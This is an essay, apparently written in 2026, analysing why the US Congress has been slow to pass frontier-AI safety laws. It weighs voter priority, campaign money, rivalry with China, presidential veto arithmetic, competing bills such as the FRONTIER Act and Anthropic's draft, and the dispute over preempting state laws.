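If legislators ignored AI because voters gave it low priority, we would expect them to act once it mattered more at elections. This fits 2026 fairly well, since most of the federal bills appeared after June and the Senate voted on data-centre costs within a week of the election. But in 2025, when very few voters named AI as a top problem, California enacted SB 53, a mild law, and the Senate rejected an unpopular one by 99 votes to 1. Legislators evidently don't need strong public pressure to take steps like these. They probably do need it for anything that would cost a large industry a lot of money, and Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, ranks AI only fourth or fifth among the issues behind the Democrats' victory. He hosts the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that treats AI risk as a priority, so he had no reason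 to play it down.

Campaign money explains less than its critics suggest. Leading the Future didn't exist until August 2025, so it can't have caused the years of inaction before that, and Public First outspent it if we accept both networks' totals. Leading the Future supported Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, but he came out for the state rules that its donors oppose. Lobbying may matter more than elections because blocking a bill takes far fewer allies than passing one. The industry's lobbying record is mixed, too. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 after a trade group had asked him to veto it, and Trahan's rewrite would let states keep stricter laws, though most of the industry wanted the opposite.

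Rivalry with China doesn't explain much of what Washington has done, though it is a good argument against a one-sided slowdown. A government that feared above all that China would catch up would keep its best chips at home. But by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 American AI chips to Chinese buyers, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe, although none had yet shipped. In Congress the rivalry has mainly helped pass one kind of AI law, limits on chip exports, which both parties can easily support because they restrict China's laboratories and not American ones. It is also hard to see why the rivalry should stop Congress from requiring incident reports, which take a company some paperwork and wouldn't give anyone the lead.

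Trump's opposition is now the largest single obstacle. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, the tactic by which a minority can block a vote, and overriding a president's veto takes two-thirds of both houses. This table assumes that every Democrat votes for the bill:

| Hurdle | Votes needed | Democratic votes | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
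| Veto override in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Veto override in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |

Winning over four Republican senators looks feasible, since several have already pushed for AI laws. Overriding a veto would require eleven, along with 31 Republican representatives, to defy their own president. Wiblin doubts that Congress could manage this at today's level of concern without weakening the rules until they were of little use. He points out that Congress could avoid a veto by attaching measures to bills the president can hardly refuse, such as the defence budget. It can also make company staff testify under oath without passing a law.

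But the president can't be the whole explanation either. Congress passed no law on frontier AI safety under Joe Biden, who was much less hostile to the idea. A Democratic governor vetoed SB 1047, and Britain's Labour government promised to legislate but hasn't.

Supporters of regulation also disagree about what they want. These are some of the proposals that members of the new Congress will have in front of them:

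| Proposal | What companies would have to do | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Stop advanced development until rules exist, never build superintelligence | A new federal department |
| FRONTIER Act | Report incidents, assess safety, accept independent audits | The Secretary of Commerce, if catastrophe is imminent |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Keep the ability to shut their systems down | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after certain catastrophic incidents |
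| Anthropic's draft bill | Test models, publish safety plans, accept outside evaluators | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| National AI Charter Act | Obtain a public charter, which Congress itself must approve for companies worth $1 billion or more | Federal regulators, by refusing approval of a high-risk system |

Someone could support both the FRONTIER Act and the kill switch, but other proposals are harder to combine. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the company's draft would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The cause would have to be a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. A supporter of Sanders's bill would think that far too narrow. Broadband Breakfast's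 *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a plan that would also give unions seats on company boards, which seems likely to put off any Republican who supports the safety rules.

The most bitter dispute is over state laws. Trahan and Obernolte's first draft, in June, would have blocked some of them for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Trahan then changed the bill so that stricter state laws would survive, which addressed that kind of criticism but put her Republican partner's support in doubt. Even if Trump dropped his objections, Congress would still have hard bargaining to do. Polls can't settle the dispute, because voters who say they want "safety standards" haven't said who should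 enforce them or whether California may set its own.

The data centres make this worse in one respect, because they let politicians oppose AI without taking a position on any of these bills. Candidates can promise voters lower electricity bills and less noise within the year if they oppose a data centre, but only a lower chance of disaster if they support safety audits.

### Whether legislators are right to move slowly

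A legislator might reasonably distrust the polls and wait, since few respondents have heard what a particular rule would cost. The size and timing of the danger are also uncertain. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents that leading laboratories have disclosed caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. Rules can also become outdated. The FRONTIER Act covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and if developers learn to build more capable models with less computation, a dangerous model might fall below that threshold.

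Badly matched laws do damage of their own. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group that fought Connecticut's law, gave an example at a debate in December that Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, describes. Some online safety laws make companies check users' ages while restricting the data they may collect to do so. He argued that conflicting state rules hit small companies hardest. His group has put the federal government's gain from a single national rule at about $600 billion by 2035, but nearly all of that is extra tax revenue that its own economist expects from faster adoption of AI. Colorado may be a better example for the cautious side. It passed an ambitious law early, then replaced it two years later. (That law was mainly about discrimination in decisions such as hiring, not about superintelligence.)

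These are good reasons to be careful with a ban, which is hard to define and would cost a great deal if the danger turned out to be small, but they are weaker reasons to delay incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and outside audits. Those measures cost little by comparison, and legislators would learn from them how often systems escape and how badly, which cautious legislators say they are waiting to find out. Anthropic's proposed rules would apply only to companies that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research, so small companies would not bear the cost. Schruers's complaint about conflicting state laws is also an argument for Congress to act quickly. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah who debated him, said that states had stepped in because Congress had not acted. He objected to blocking state laws even for three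 years, which he called "a lifetime in AI".

Waiting doesn't guarantee a more careful law, either. Wiblin expects the next big push to come after another shocking incident, when angry voters want somebody punished and most legislators know little about the subject. He may be wrong about the timing, but Congress has often legislated in a hurry after disasters. A member who fears hasty rules therefore has a reason to draft good ones now, even without intending to vote for them yet.
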